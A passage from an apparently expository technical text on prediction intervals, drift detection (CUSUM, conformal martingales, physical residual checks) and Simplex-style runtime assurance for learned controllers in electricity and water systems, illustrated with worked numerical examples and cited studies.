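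Engineers can use the same ranking argument to set an alarm threshold on any uncertainty score. Suppose they record the ensemble spread in 99 ordinary hours and set the alarm just above the 95th smallest value. If later hours are exchangeable with these, the alarm will sound in 5% of them, or about 438 times a year, and most of these will be false alarms. Engineers can't estimate the rate of missed detections from ordinary hours, because that requires a sample of dangerous states.

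A band of constant width is crude because some hours are harder to predict. One remedy is to divide each past error by the ensemble spread at the time and rank the ratios instead. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, an ordinary day with a spread of 0.65 GW gets a half-width of 1.6 GW, and the cold morning with a spread of 3.2 GW gets 8 GW. The upper end of the band that morning is then 70 GW, just above the 69 GW that demand reached. The guarantee does not cover that morning, because the calibration data contained none like it, but the band at least widens when the networks disagree.

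In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) applied this scaling to seven-member ensemble forecasts of solar irradiance and wind speed, up to 12 hours ahead, at four sites from Phoenix to Cape Town. They set a minimum spread, because the ratios would become extremely large when the members nearly agreed, and they calibrated upward and downward errors separately. They report near-nominal coverage with the same settings at every site. The data came from a reconstruction of past weather, so the result does not cover faults at a solar or wind farm.

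### Average coverage and rare states

Hourly loads are not exchangeable, because one hot afternoon tends to follow another, but this dependence need not ruin coverage. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) prove in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* that, for a broad class of dependent series, coverage approaches the target as data accumulate, provided that the series' statistical behaviour stays the same over time. They then put 90% bands around the New York grid operator's day-ahead load forecasts, recalibrating each day on about two years of past errors. From January 2014 to August 2026, the bands covered 89.5% of 111,010 hours, with an average width of about 1,017 MW. But a constant-width version covered 83.3% of hours in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019.

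Average coverage can hide much lower coverage in rare conditions. If storms make up 2% of hours and the band contains the true value in 40% of those hours and 91% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%. An operator who tracks only the overall figure would miss the low coverage during storms.

Golkar, de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, calibrated 90% intervals for the severity of US power outages on 2023 data and tested them on 2024 data. Overall coverage was 86.1%, but it was only 47.6% for tropical cyclones and 58.4% for floods. The 2023 data contained only 448 six-hour county records of tropical cyclone outages, while the 2024 data contained 1,783, from storms that included Beryl, Helene and Milton. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which standard conformal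 prediction falls short of its target coverage when difficult cases become more common than they were in the calibration data.

Calibrating each type of hazard separately raised coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2% and widened the intervals by 11% on average. Golkar and colleagues call this a diagnostic, since the hazard labels came from reports compiled after the storms. An operator would need labels based on the weather forecast. Adding the training year to the calibration set cut overall coverage to 79.1%, because a model's errors on its own training data are smaller than its errors on new data.

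No refinement removes the problem completely. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) notes from earlier theory that, without further assumptions, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible input would have to return infinitely wide bands. Engineers can only choose the conditions that matter, such as severe cold or the hours after a line fault, and collect enough errors in each.

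### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the band as outcomes arrive. It replaces the fixed target *α* in the ranking rule with a working error level *αₜ*, and updates it after each forecast:

*αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)*

Here *errₜ* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside, and *γ* is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. A lower working level selects a larger past error, so the band widens after misses and slowly narrows after hits.

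Adding up the updates over *T* forecasts gives

*average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/(γT)*

The working level cannot drift far outside the range 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the band becomes infinite and always contains the outcome, so the level rises again. The level falls once it passes 1, because the band is then empty and every forecast counts as a miss. If the level starts at 0.1, the average miss rate over *T* forecasts therefore stays within about 90/*T* of the target, however conditions change. That is about 1 percentage point for a year of hourly forecasts, but 25 points for a year of daily forecasts, which is too loose to be much of a guarantee.

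The formula gives no guarantee for any particular hour. In the first hour of a cold spell, the band is as narrow as it was the day before. Suppose the list of 99 past errors stays fixed and every hour is a miss. After ten misses, the working level is 0.01 and the half-width equals the largest past error, perhaps 2.6 GW, while the forecast is 7 GW too low. After the eleventh miss, the level is 0.001 and the half-width would be the 100th smallest of 99 errors. No such error exists, so the band goes directly from too narrow to infinite, which makes it useless. Adding new errors to the list helps, but the error of a day-ahead forecast is known only a day later. A larger step makes the band react faster but leaves it less stable in normal times.

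An operator should look beyond the long-run coverage rate, because nine infinite bands followed by one empty one would achieve exactly 90% coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tests several online methods on 2,000 half-hours of electricity demand in New South Wales. DtACI, a variant of adaptive conformal inference, covered 93.9% of outcomes, but it once missed six in a row, and its average width was infinite because at least one band had no limit. The paper's proposed method covered 93.3%, with a longest run of three misses and a finite average width.

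### Coverage after conditions change

Correcting prediction intervals online, using recent forecast errors, can bring their coverage closer to the target. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, forecast the power drawn by 448 graphics processors in a computing cluster. In mid-May 2021, the average number in use rose from about 250 to about 350. A model based on decision trees was trained on data from March to June, but its 90% intervals for one-day-ahead forecasts covered only 63.4% of outcomes in August and September. The correction shifted the intervals' limits according to errors from the previous 14 days in similar workload conditions, and coverage rose to 87.3%.

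The test behind that figure began more than two months after usage rose, so the 14-day window contained only errors from the busier period. The figure does not show what coverage would have been in the first few days after the rise. A neural network that took the last 24 hours of load as input had 87.6% coverage without correction. Adding the correction widened its intervals from 10.9 to 12.6 kW and made its forecasts slightly worse. Yao and colleagues therefore regard the correction as a safety net with a small drawback, which seems fair for gradual or lasting changes.

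Coverage also recovered partly or fully on other electricity data. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites work on European day-ahead prices in which feedback control raised coverage from about 74% to its 80% target. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports that an online method achieved coverage close to a 90% target on electricity demand in Ordos, China.

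Without feedback from the new conditions, coverage can fall far below its target. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. One test used power plant data from hotter weather than any in the training data. On random splits of familiar data, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an interval. Improvements from tuning on familiar data did not predict improvements under hard shift.

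The loss of coverage is also hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight, but their readings were almost uncorrelated with how much coverage fell.

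### Declining to predict

The twelfth method in the engineering benchmark could decline to answer. It gives more weight to past errors from inputs similar to the new ones, and returns an infinite interval when there are too few similar inputs. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses similar weighting for renewable energy, so that exchangeability has to hold only among similar conditions. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, the twelfth method declined 85% of the hard-shift cases on average. Its coverage was close to the target on most of the cases it answered, but on a concrete-strength dataset it covered only 67% of the few it accepted.

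Under selective prediction, the software uses the model's output when the uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Engineers choose the threshold from a risk-coverage curve. For each possible threshold, they calculate coverage, which here means the share of cases the model answers rather than the share of outcomes inside a band, and risk, the error rate among the answered cases. Risk falls as the threshold gets stricter if the score is informative, and the curve stays flat if it is not.

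Suppose a load forecaster made a bad forecast, one off by more than 3 GW, in 50 of 1,000 past hours. A missed detection is a bad forecast that the software accepted, and a false alarm is a good one that it rejected. The last three columns give the total cost if a false alarm costs 1 and a missed detection costs 5, 20 or 100.

| Maximum ensemble spread | Hours answered | Missed detections | Risk | False alarms | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 |
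|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 250 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 2.0 GW | 950 | 25 | 2.6% | 25 | 150 | 525 | 2,525 |
| 1.0 GW | 850 | 10 | 1.2% | 110 | 160 | 310 | 1,110 |
| 0.5 GW | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 354 | 374 | 434 | 754 |

The best limit is 2.0 GW if a missed detection costs five times as much as a false alarm, 1.0 GW at twenty times and 0.5 GW at a hundred times. If the model's probability of a bad error is calibrated, the same reasoning gives a direct rule. Reject the forecast when that probability exceeds

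*c_F/(c_F + c_M)*

where *c_F* is the cost of a false alarm and *c_M* the cost of a missed detection. At a ratio of 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. Both calculations assume that the fallback copes with the rejected hours. If it also fails in some of them, rejecting a bad forecast saves less.

The cost of a missed detection is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. When Golkar and colleagues estimated the benefit of sending repair crews early, the assumed value of undelivered electricity changed the result by a factor of ten. Operators can partly avoid this problem by calculating the range of cost ratios for which each threshold is best. In the table, lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.0 GW adds 85 false alarms and avoids 15 missed detections, which lowers the total cost if a missed detection costs more than about 6 times as much as a false alarm. Lowering it further to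 0.5 GW reduces the total cost only if that ratio is above about 41. Staff who are confident that the true ratio lies between 6 and 41 can choose 1.0 GW without an exact figure.

Decisions that last for several hours need a threshold for the whole period. A band that covers each hour with 90% probability will usually cover all 24 hours of a day less often. But treating the hours as independent can make the threshold too cautious. Yao and colleagues sized a power reserve for the largest shortfall over 24 hours. Holding a kilowatt of reserve cost a tenth as much as being a kilowatt short, which implies a reserve that is too small 10% of the time. Simulating each hour's error separately gave a reserve of 9.43 kW, which was too small only 3.3% of the time and so was needlessly expensive. Preserving how past errors followed one another reduced the reserve to 7.59 kW and the cost by 10.6%, with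 a shortfall rate of 7.6%.

A risk-coverage curve is based on past data, so it can shift when conditions change. Lawal and colleagues found that ensemble spread ranked forecast errors correctly even where it underestimated their size, which gives some support to setting thresholds on spread. If the ranking holds, an operator could still reject the most doubtful forecasts first, although the old limit of 1.0 GW might let through far more bad ones than before.

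### Conformal bands and epistemic uncertainty

A serious objection to conformal prediction is that its bands do not measure epistemic uncertainty. A band's width reflects all the errors in the calibration data, including any systematic ones, but does not show whether more data would reduce them. Azizi and colleagues argue that most conformal methods, including those that predict separate upper and lower limits for each input, capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

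Their method, CLEAR, combines an estimate of each kind:

*half-width = γ₁ × aleatoric estimate + γ₂ × epistemic estimate*

The epistemic estimate comes from the spread of an ensemble, and the aleatoric estimate comes from a model trained on the ensemble's errors. The software tries more than 4,000 values of the ratio *γ₂/γ₁*. For each ratio, it finds the smallest *γ₁* that gives the required coverage on the calibration data. It then keeps the ratio with the best combined score for coverage and width.

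The weights moved in the expected direction in a test on house prices. With only two facts about each house, the aleatoric part dominated. With all 80 facts and a fifth of the training data, the epistemic part was about 250 times larger. Across 17 datasets, 95% intervals built from the epistemic estimate alone were 17.5% wider on average than CLEAR's. Intervals from a standard aleatoric method were 28.3% wider, but those from an improved aleatoric method, also trained on the ensemble's errors, were within 3% of CLEAR's width. Most of the gain over the standard method therefore seems to come from better estimates of noise.

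CLEAR is a reasonable answer to the objection for inputs that resemble the calibration data. In simulations it also kept roughly the right coverage where training data were sparse. But the 17 real datasets were split randomly, so they do not test a change in conditions, and Azizi and colleagues leave time series to future work. A load forecaster calibrated on mild winters would learn its weights from days when the networks mostly agreed, and those weights might be wrong in deep cold. Weighting also cannot make up for an error that all the networks share.

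## Detecting that operating conditions have changed

A threshold set on past data keeps its error rates only while conditions stay the same, so operators also need to notice when conditions change. Spotting a single out-of-distribution input, such as a morning at −20 °C, is a separate task from spotting a shift in a stream of readings. For example, the flow from a pump that wears out over six months may not look odd on any particular day.

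### Judging a single input

Ensemble disagreement is an indirect sign of an unfamiliar input, and the networks may still agree on one. Out-of-distribution detectors instead compare the input with the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector stores the training inputs, usually as the internal features that a network computes from them. For a new input with features *z*, it finds the distance to the *k*-th closest stored example, *z₍ₖ₎*:

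*r_k = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖*

The software flags the input if this distance exceeds a limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a version that first rescales the new input's features to length 1. Suppose the detector for the mild-winter forecaster uses only temperature, with *k* = 5, and the five coldest training mornings were between −9 and −7 °C. A morning at −20 °C then has a distance of 13 °C, while most ordinary mornings have a distance of a fraction of a degree. Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first prevents one corrupted record near −20 °C from making that morning's distance small.

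A density detector estimates how common similar inputs were. One way is to place a small bump *K* over each of the *n* training inputs and average their heights at the new input:

*p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)*

A low value indicates that the input is unfamiliar. This works well with two or three measurements, but with dozens, the training data are sparse almost everywhere, so the estimate becomes unreliable.

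The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how the measurements vary together:

*D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)*

Here *μ* is the average input and *Σ* the covariance matrix. If winter temperature and load have a correlation of −0.9, a morning one standard deviation colder than average, with load one standard deviation above average, has a *D²* of about 1. With the same load on a morning one standard deviation warmer than average, *D²* is 20. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but the combination is very rare. If the measurements are normally distributed, *D²* exceeds 9.2 on only 1% of familiar mornings.

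This distance can mislead because it assumes that the data form a single cloud. If a model's training data covered only summers and winters, the centre would lie near spring conditions, and a spring day would be rated more familiar than any day in the data. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this mistake. Both methods can still miss deep cold if the network's features do not preserve distance.

Researchers usually compare detectors with two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The name is confusing for operators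 because a "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepted.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports both measures for a network trained on small photographs in ten classes and then tested on pictures from other collections. Four of its results are below.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Network's highest class probability | 92.1% | 50.0% |
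| Energy score, computed from the network's raw outputs | 92.4% | 30.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.6% | 35.9% |
| Nearest neighbour (the paper's own method) | 97.6% | 12.2% |

The first two detectors have almost the same AUROC, but one misses half of the unfamiliar pictures and the other less than a third. The Mahalanobis detector misses fewer than the class probability despite having a worse AUROC. Operators should therefore ask for the miss rate at the threshold they intend to use. The ranking may not hold for pump or feeder data. Even the best of these detectors missed 37% of the unfamiliar pictures when the network was trained on a hundred classes.

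### Frequent checks and rare changes

The threshold used to compute FPR95 rejects 5% of familiar inputs. A monitor that checks every five minutes makes 8,640 checks in 30 days, so this threshold would produce 432 false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common familiar and unfamiliar inputs are. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that AUROC can mislead when the two are not equally common.

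A stricter limit with a 1% false-alarm rate still gives about 86 false alarms in 30 days. Suppose one real change occurs in that time and the monitor has a 95% chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are real is then

*0.95/(0.95 + 86.4) ≈ 0.011*

or about 1 in 90. CISA warns that erroneous alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and staff who found 89 of 90 alarms empty would have good reason to stop looking. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,000 checks. Setting such a limit by ranking past scores takes at least 9,000 familiar readings, or a month of data, and considerably more if neighbouring readings resemble each other.

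The calculation counts a real change as a single event, but a change such as a replaced pump lasts, so the monitor can check for it again five minutes later. If the monitor waits for three alarms in a row and the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the monitor still has an 86% chance of catching the change in the first three checks. Real readings are not independent, since a passing cloud that causes a false alarm at one check will probably cause another at the next. The principle of accumulating evidence is still sound, and methods for data streams are built on it.

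### Comparing two windows of data

A two-sample test compares a recent window of readings with a reference window. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. For each possible value, it compares the share of readings below that value in the two windows, and it takes the largest gap. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles several measurements together. It uses a kernel *k* to score how similar two readings are, and computes

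*MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)*

where *x* and *x′* come from the reference window and *y* and *y′* from the recent one. If nothing has changed, readings resemble each other as much across the windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set a limit, the software shuffles the readings between the two windows many times, recomputes the value each time, and sounds an alarm if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

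Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, a histogram comparison common in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with 150 and on fewer than 2 with 200. Chance explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, it produces an average index of about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for 50 records. That is just under the usual alarm limit of 0.2, and the test covered 14 features.

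Few false alarms can also mean that a detector hardly reacts to anything. When Singh then shifted recorded ages by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings almost never detected the change, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught it on up to 90% of days. Some of Singh's other figures look doubtful. A test with a 5% error rate should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 even if it monitors only one feature, but the tables list 0.4 days or fewer for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Singh also writes that correcting for multiple features cut false alarms substantially, but the counts in the tables are the same with and without the correction.

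Setting detector thresholds on shuffled infrastructure data is risky because shuffling destroys the time order. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds on shuffled data to give false alarms in 5% of runs. On two streams in their original order, the rate was between 68% and 99% because the data were drifting anyway. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all the changes they were meant to find. A utility can reduce the problem by comparing similar periods, such as this January with earlier Januaries, but this leaves a much smaller reference sample.

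### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. Let *zₙ* be the latest reading's deviation from its normal average, in standard deviations. The rule for upward changes is

*Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)*

with an alarm when *Cₙ* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* pulls the sum back down in normal times, and the sum restarts at zero whenever it would go negative. A mirror-image sum covers downward changes. The best allowance for catching a shift of a given size is half that size, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, so *k* = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Here is the rule at work on made-up forecast errors, with *h* = 5.

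| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error *z* | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sum *C* | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

The alarm sounds at reading 8, although no single error exceeded 2 standard deviations. The sum was last zero at reading 2, so the change probably began at reading 3. Engineers can look up that time in the maintenance log.

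With these settings, the rule takes 10.38 readings on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation, according to tables in the manual for the statistics software SAS. False alarms occur every 931 readings on average with the upward sum alone, and every 465 with both sums. A simpler chart, which sounds an alarm only when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, takes about 44 readings to catch the same shift, according to the software maker JMP. That chart is slightly faster for shifts of 3 standard deviations or more, so many plants run both.

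With readings every five minutes, these figures mean an average delay of 52 minutes and about 19 false alarms in 30 days, which is still too many for most control rooms. Raising the limit *h* from 5 to 6 cuts false alarms to about 7 a month and adds only 2 readings to the average delay. According to a standard approximation that Bourazas gives, a limit of about 10.4 would cut false alarms to one a year, with an average delay of about 21 readings, or 105 minutes.

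All of these figures assume that readings are independent, but five-minute readings of load or water level are not. In Bourazas's example, a one-sided CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5. The usual remedy is to forecast each reading from the previous one and apply the rule to the forecast errors. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection, because the forecasts soon adapt to the shift. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to about 0.58 standard deviations in the forecast errors, and the average delay grows from 10 readings to nearly 30.

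### Conformal test martingales

A CUSUM left running long enough is certain to raise a false alarm. Conformal test martingales limit the probability of ever raising one, and they do not require normally distributed readings. They first rank each new reading's unfamiliarity score against reference scores, much as conformal prediction ranks errors. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the p-value as the share of scores that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If only 4 of 99 reference scores are higher, the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. As long as nothing changes, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

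The software then places imaginary bets that the p-values will be small. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each reading by, for example,

*1.5 − p*

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If nothing has changed, the average factor is exactly 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Nine readings in a row with a p-value of 0.05 would raise the wealth from 1 to 28 and set off the alarm.

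Two problems make the basic version slow. If the software keeps adding new readings to the reference sample, the sample fills up with changed readings after a change, and later ones no longer look unusual. Keeping the sample fixed avoids this, but then any chance peculiarity of the sample affects every p-value, so the bets are no longer quite fair. One remedy subtracts a small penalty from each bet to cover the error. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each next rank given the earlier ones.

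The second problem is that penalized bets lose wealth during a long run of normal readings, and the monitor has to win it back before it can sound an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured this effect on simulated readings with a shift of one standard deviation. An earlier method had a median delay of 24 readings if the shift came at once, but 216 if it came after 4,000 normal readings. At one reading every five minutes, that is an 18-hour delay after about two weeks of normal readings. The paper's own method holds back part of its wealth and starts a new round of betting at every reading. After 4,000 normal readings, it caught 90% of shifts within 72 readings, while the earlier method needed 245.

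Liu and colleagues also prove that any detector with a fixed lifetime limit on false alarms must become more cautious over time, so some slowing is unavoidable. With the handbook settings, a two-sided CUSUM would catch the same shift in about 10 readings but raise 8 or 9 false alarms in the 4,000 readings without a shift. CUSUM seems the better choice where a false alarm requires only a quick look at a screen. If each alarm takes a controller out of service, the lifetime guarantee is worth a longer delay. The guarantee also assumes independent readings, so utilities would have to apply this method to forecast errors too.

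### What has changed, and whether it matters

An alarm is more useful if it shows what kind of change has occurred, because the remedies differ.

| What changes | Example | Visible without outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A winter colder than any in the training data | Yes |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Homes switch to electric heating, so the same temperature brings more load | No, unless the inputs change too |
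| The plant itself | A new pump moves more water at the same speed, or a crew rewires a feeder | Sometimes, through physical checks or unusual combinations of readings |

*What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors on data streams where the type of change was known. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and the true values the model tried to predict. Detectors that monitored the model's errors signalled a need for retraining even when only the inputs had shifted. Several also performed badly when required to give no false alarms on unchanged data. Under that requirement, Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, missed every change in one standard test stream, and two other detectors gave false alarms at every setting tried.

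Prediction errors can reveal a change only once the outcome is known. That may take months for a model that predicts equipment failures, but only a minute for a learned controller that predicts the tank level one minute ahead. Comparing such short-term predictions with the next reading is probably the quickest way to notice a replaced pump. CISA names altered production processes as one cause of declining accuracy, and a utility can catch many of these changes without statistics by having work orders trigger a check of the model.

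Unfamiliar inputs are not always harmful. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a hospital that begins to see younger patients. The inputs have shifted, but young patients were well represented in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. An operator would consider an alarm here false, although it would be scored as a correct detection on a benchmark.

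Prinster and colleagues propose running two martingales, one on the inputs and one on the model's errors. When the inputs shift, their system gives more weight to past errors from inputs like the new ones, so that the second martingale does not raise an alarm if the model is still predicting well. For a load forecaster, a run of mornings at the cold end of the training range should set off only the first. Much colder weather, beyond that range, would set off both. The spread of electric heating would set off only the second on days with ordinary weather. The cause is harder to identify when two changes coincide, such as a cold spell just after many homes have changed their heating. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also uses separate scores for changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the second score can be computed only with observed outcomes.

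A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Input detectors raise no alarm on a mild day, however many homes have switched to electric heating. They also miss conditions that affect the outcome but are not among the inputs, such as a breaker that someone left open.

Statistical tests can sometimes detect a change in the plant, such as a leak, without outcome data. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a detector for the Hanoi and ZJ water networks. A neural network compresses the sensor readings, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a recent window of the compressed values with a reference window. A moderately low p-value raises a warning, which expires if nothing more happens, and a very low one raises an alarm. The software then retrains the neural network on readings collected since the warning or after the alarm.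 This is convenient after a harmless change, but someone should confirm the cause before retraining, because if a leak is still running, the retrained detector would treat it as normal.

Reported detection delays can also be misleading. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) averages delay only over the changes that a detector caught, so a detector that misses all the slow changes can look fast. The delays and false-alarm rates that Singh and Liu and colleagues report come from census records, photographs and simulated data. A utility can get better figures for its own site by running the detector on old data, measuring the delay after known events, such as a pump replacement, and counting false alarms per month in the quiet periods between them.

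### Checks against physical laws

Water and electricity obey conservation laws, which give engineers a check that needs no training data. For a tank with surface area *A*, the change in level *Δh* over a time *Δt* has to match the flows in and out:

*residual = (inflow − outflow) × Δt − A × Δh*

If 60 cubic metres flow into a tank of 100 square metres in an hour and 40 flow out, the level should rise by 20 cm. If it rises by only 5 cm, 15 cubic metres are missing, and either the tank is leaking or a sensor is wrong. With flow meters accurate to about 2%, the gap between the expected and measured volumes normally varies by about 1.4 cubic metres, so 15 is far more than normal meter error would produce.

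A leak of 1 cubic metre an hour would be too small to distinguish from that noise in any single reading, but engineers can detect it by running a CUSUM on the residuals. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, detection would take about 20 hours on average. This works only if the meters' errors are random from hour to hour. The error from a meter that always reads 2% high adds up just as a leak does, so engineers first need to measure the average residual while the tank is known to be sound.

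The same reasoning applies to a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a group of customers. Suppose feeder A delivers 5.0 MW while the customers on record use 4.3 MW and calculated losses are 0.2 MW, leaving a residual of 0.5 MW. If neighbouring feeder B has a residual of −0.5 MW, a crew has probably moved some customers from B to A without updating the records. On a meshed grid, engineers fit a power-flow model to all the measurements and compare each measured voltage and flow with its fitted value. Large residuals around one substation suggest that the model has the wrong position for a switch there.

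These residuals often help locate the fault as well as detect it, which a distance detector seldom does. But they require enough meters to measure the same quantity in more than one way, and manipulated readings can still balance. They also can't detect unfamiliar weather. When demand reaches 69 GW on the coldest morning, generation still equals demand plus losses, so every residual can be close to zero while the load forecast is 7 GW too low.

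## Deciding when to switch away from the learned controller

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from the learned controller to a fallback policy that engineers have verified. Timing the switch is difficult because the fallback can recover the system only from some states, so the monitor must act before the system leaves them.

### From Simplex to neural controllers

Runtime assurance grew out of a method for upgrading control software while the plant keeps running. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998 and Sha in 2001. At each step, the new controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks whether it would take the plant to a state from which the older, verified controller could no longer guarantee safety. If so, the older controller takes over. Engineers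 verify only the older controller and the switching rule, which are both small and predictable.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This suits learned models, which operators retrain often. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter, which dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

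*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the Simplex design to neural networks trained by trial and error. While the fallback is in charge, the software retrains the network with a penalty for the kind of action that caused the switch, and later returns control to the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex, letting the learned controller propose actions but giving it only conditional authority over the plant.

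### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

The switching rule depends on three sets of states, each inside the one before:

- The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the safe set from then on.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge.

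Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent a crash. A monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set therefore switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues call this outer set the constraint set and use "safe set" for the inner one, so engineers who compare designs should check the definitions. Al-Eryani describes confusing the two sets as a common error in applied runtime assurance.

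The recoverable set depends on the fallback. In one test by Phan and colleagues, the fallback for a small rover is to brake as hard as possible. From its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.20 m to stop. It also needs a clearance of 0.20 m and a sensor margin of 0.01 m, so at top speed it is recoverable only if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. Stronger brakes would shorten the stopping distance and so enlarge the recoverable set.

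### A one-variable example

Let *x* be the deviation of some quantity, such as a pressure, from its target. It grows by 10% a step unless a controller pushes it back:

*xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ*

Suppose the deviation *x* grows by 10% each step, the safe limit is 10, and the fallback can reduce *x* by at most 0.5 a step. The fallback can hold *x* steady at 5 and can reduce it only from below 5. At 6, *x* is still 40% below the limit, but switching then is too late to prevent a violation. The next values are 6.10, 6.21 and 6.33, and *x* passes 10 after 17 steps.

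According to Al-Eryani, there is generally a gap between the safe and recoverable sets when the fallback's strongest push is smaller than the growth rate times the safe limit. Here that product is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so a fallback that could push by 1 could hold the deviation even at 10.

The trigger has to be lower still if the fallback does not act at once. Suppose the learned controller can push outward by 0.2 a step, and three steps pass between the monitor's last quiet check and the fallback's first action. In the worst case, the deviation then reaches

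*1.1³x + 0.2(1 + 1.1 + 1.1²) = 1.331x + 0.662*

This must not exceed 5, so the monitor must trigger above about 3.26. From 3.26, the worst case is 3.79, then 4.36, then 5.00. The same calculation gives the following limits for other delays.

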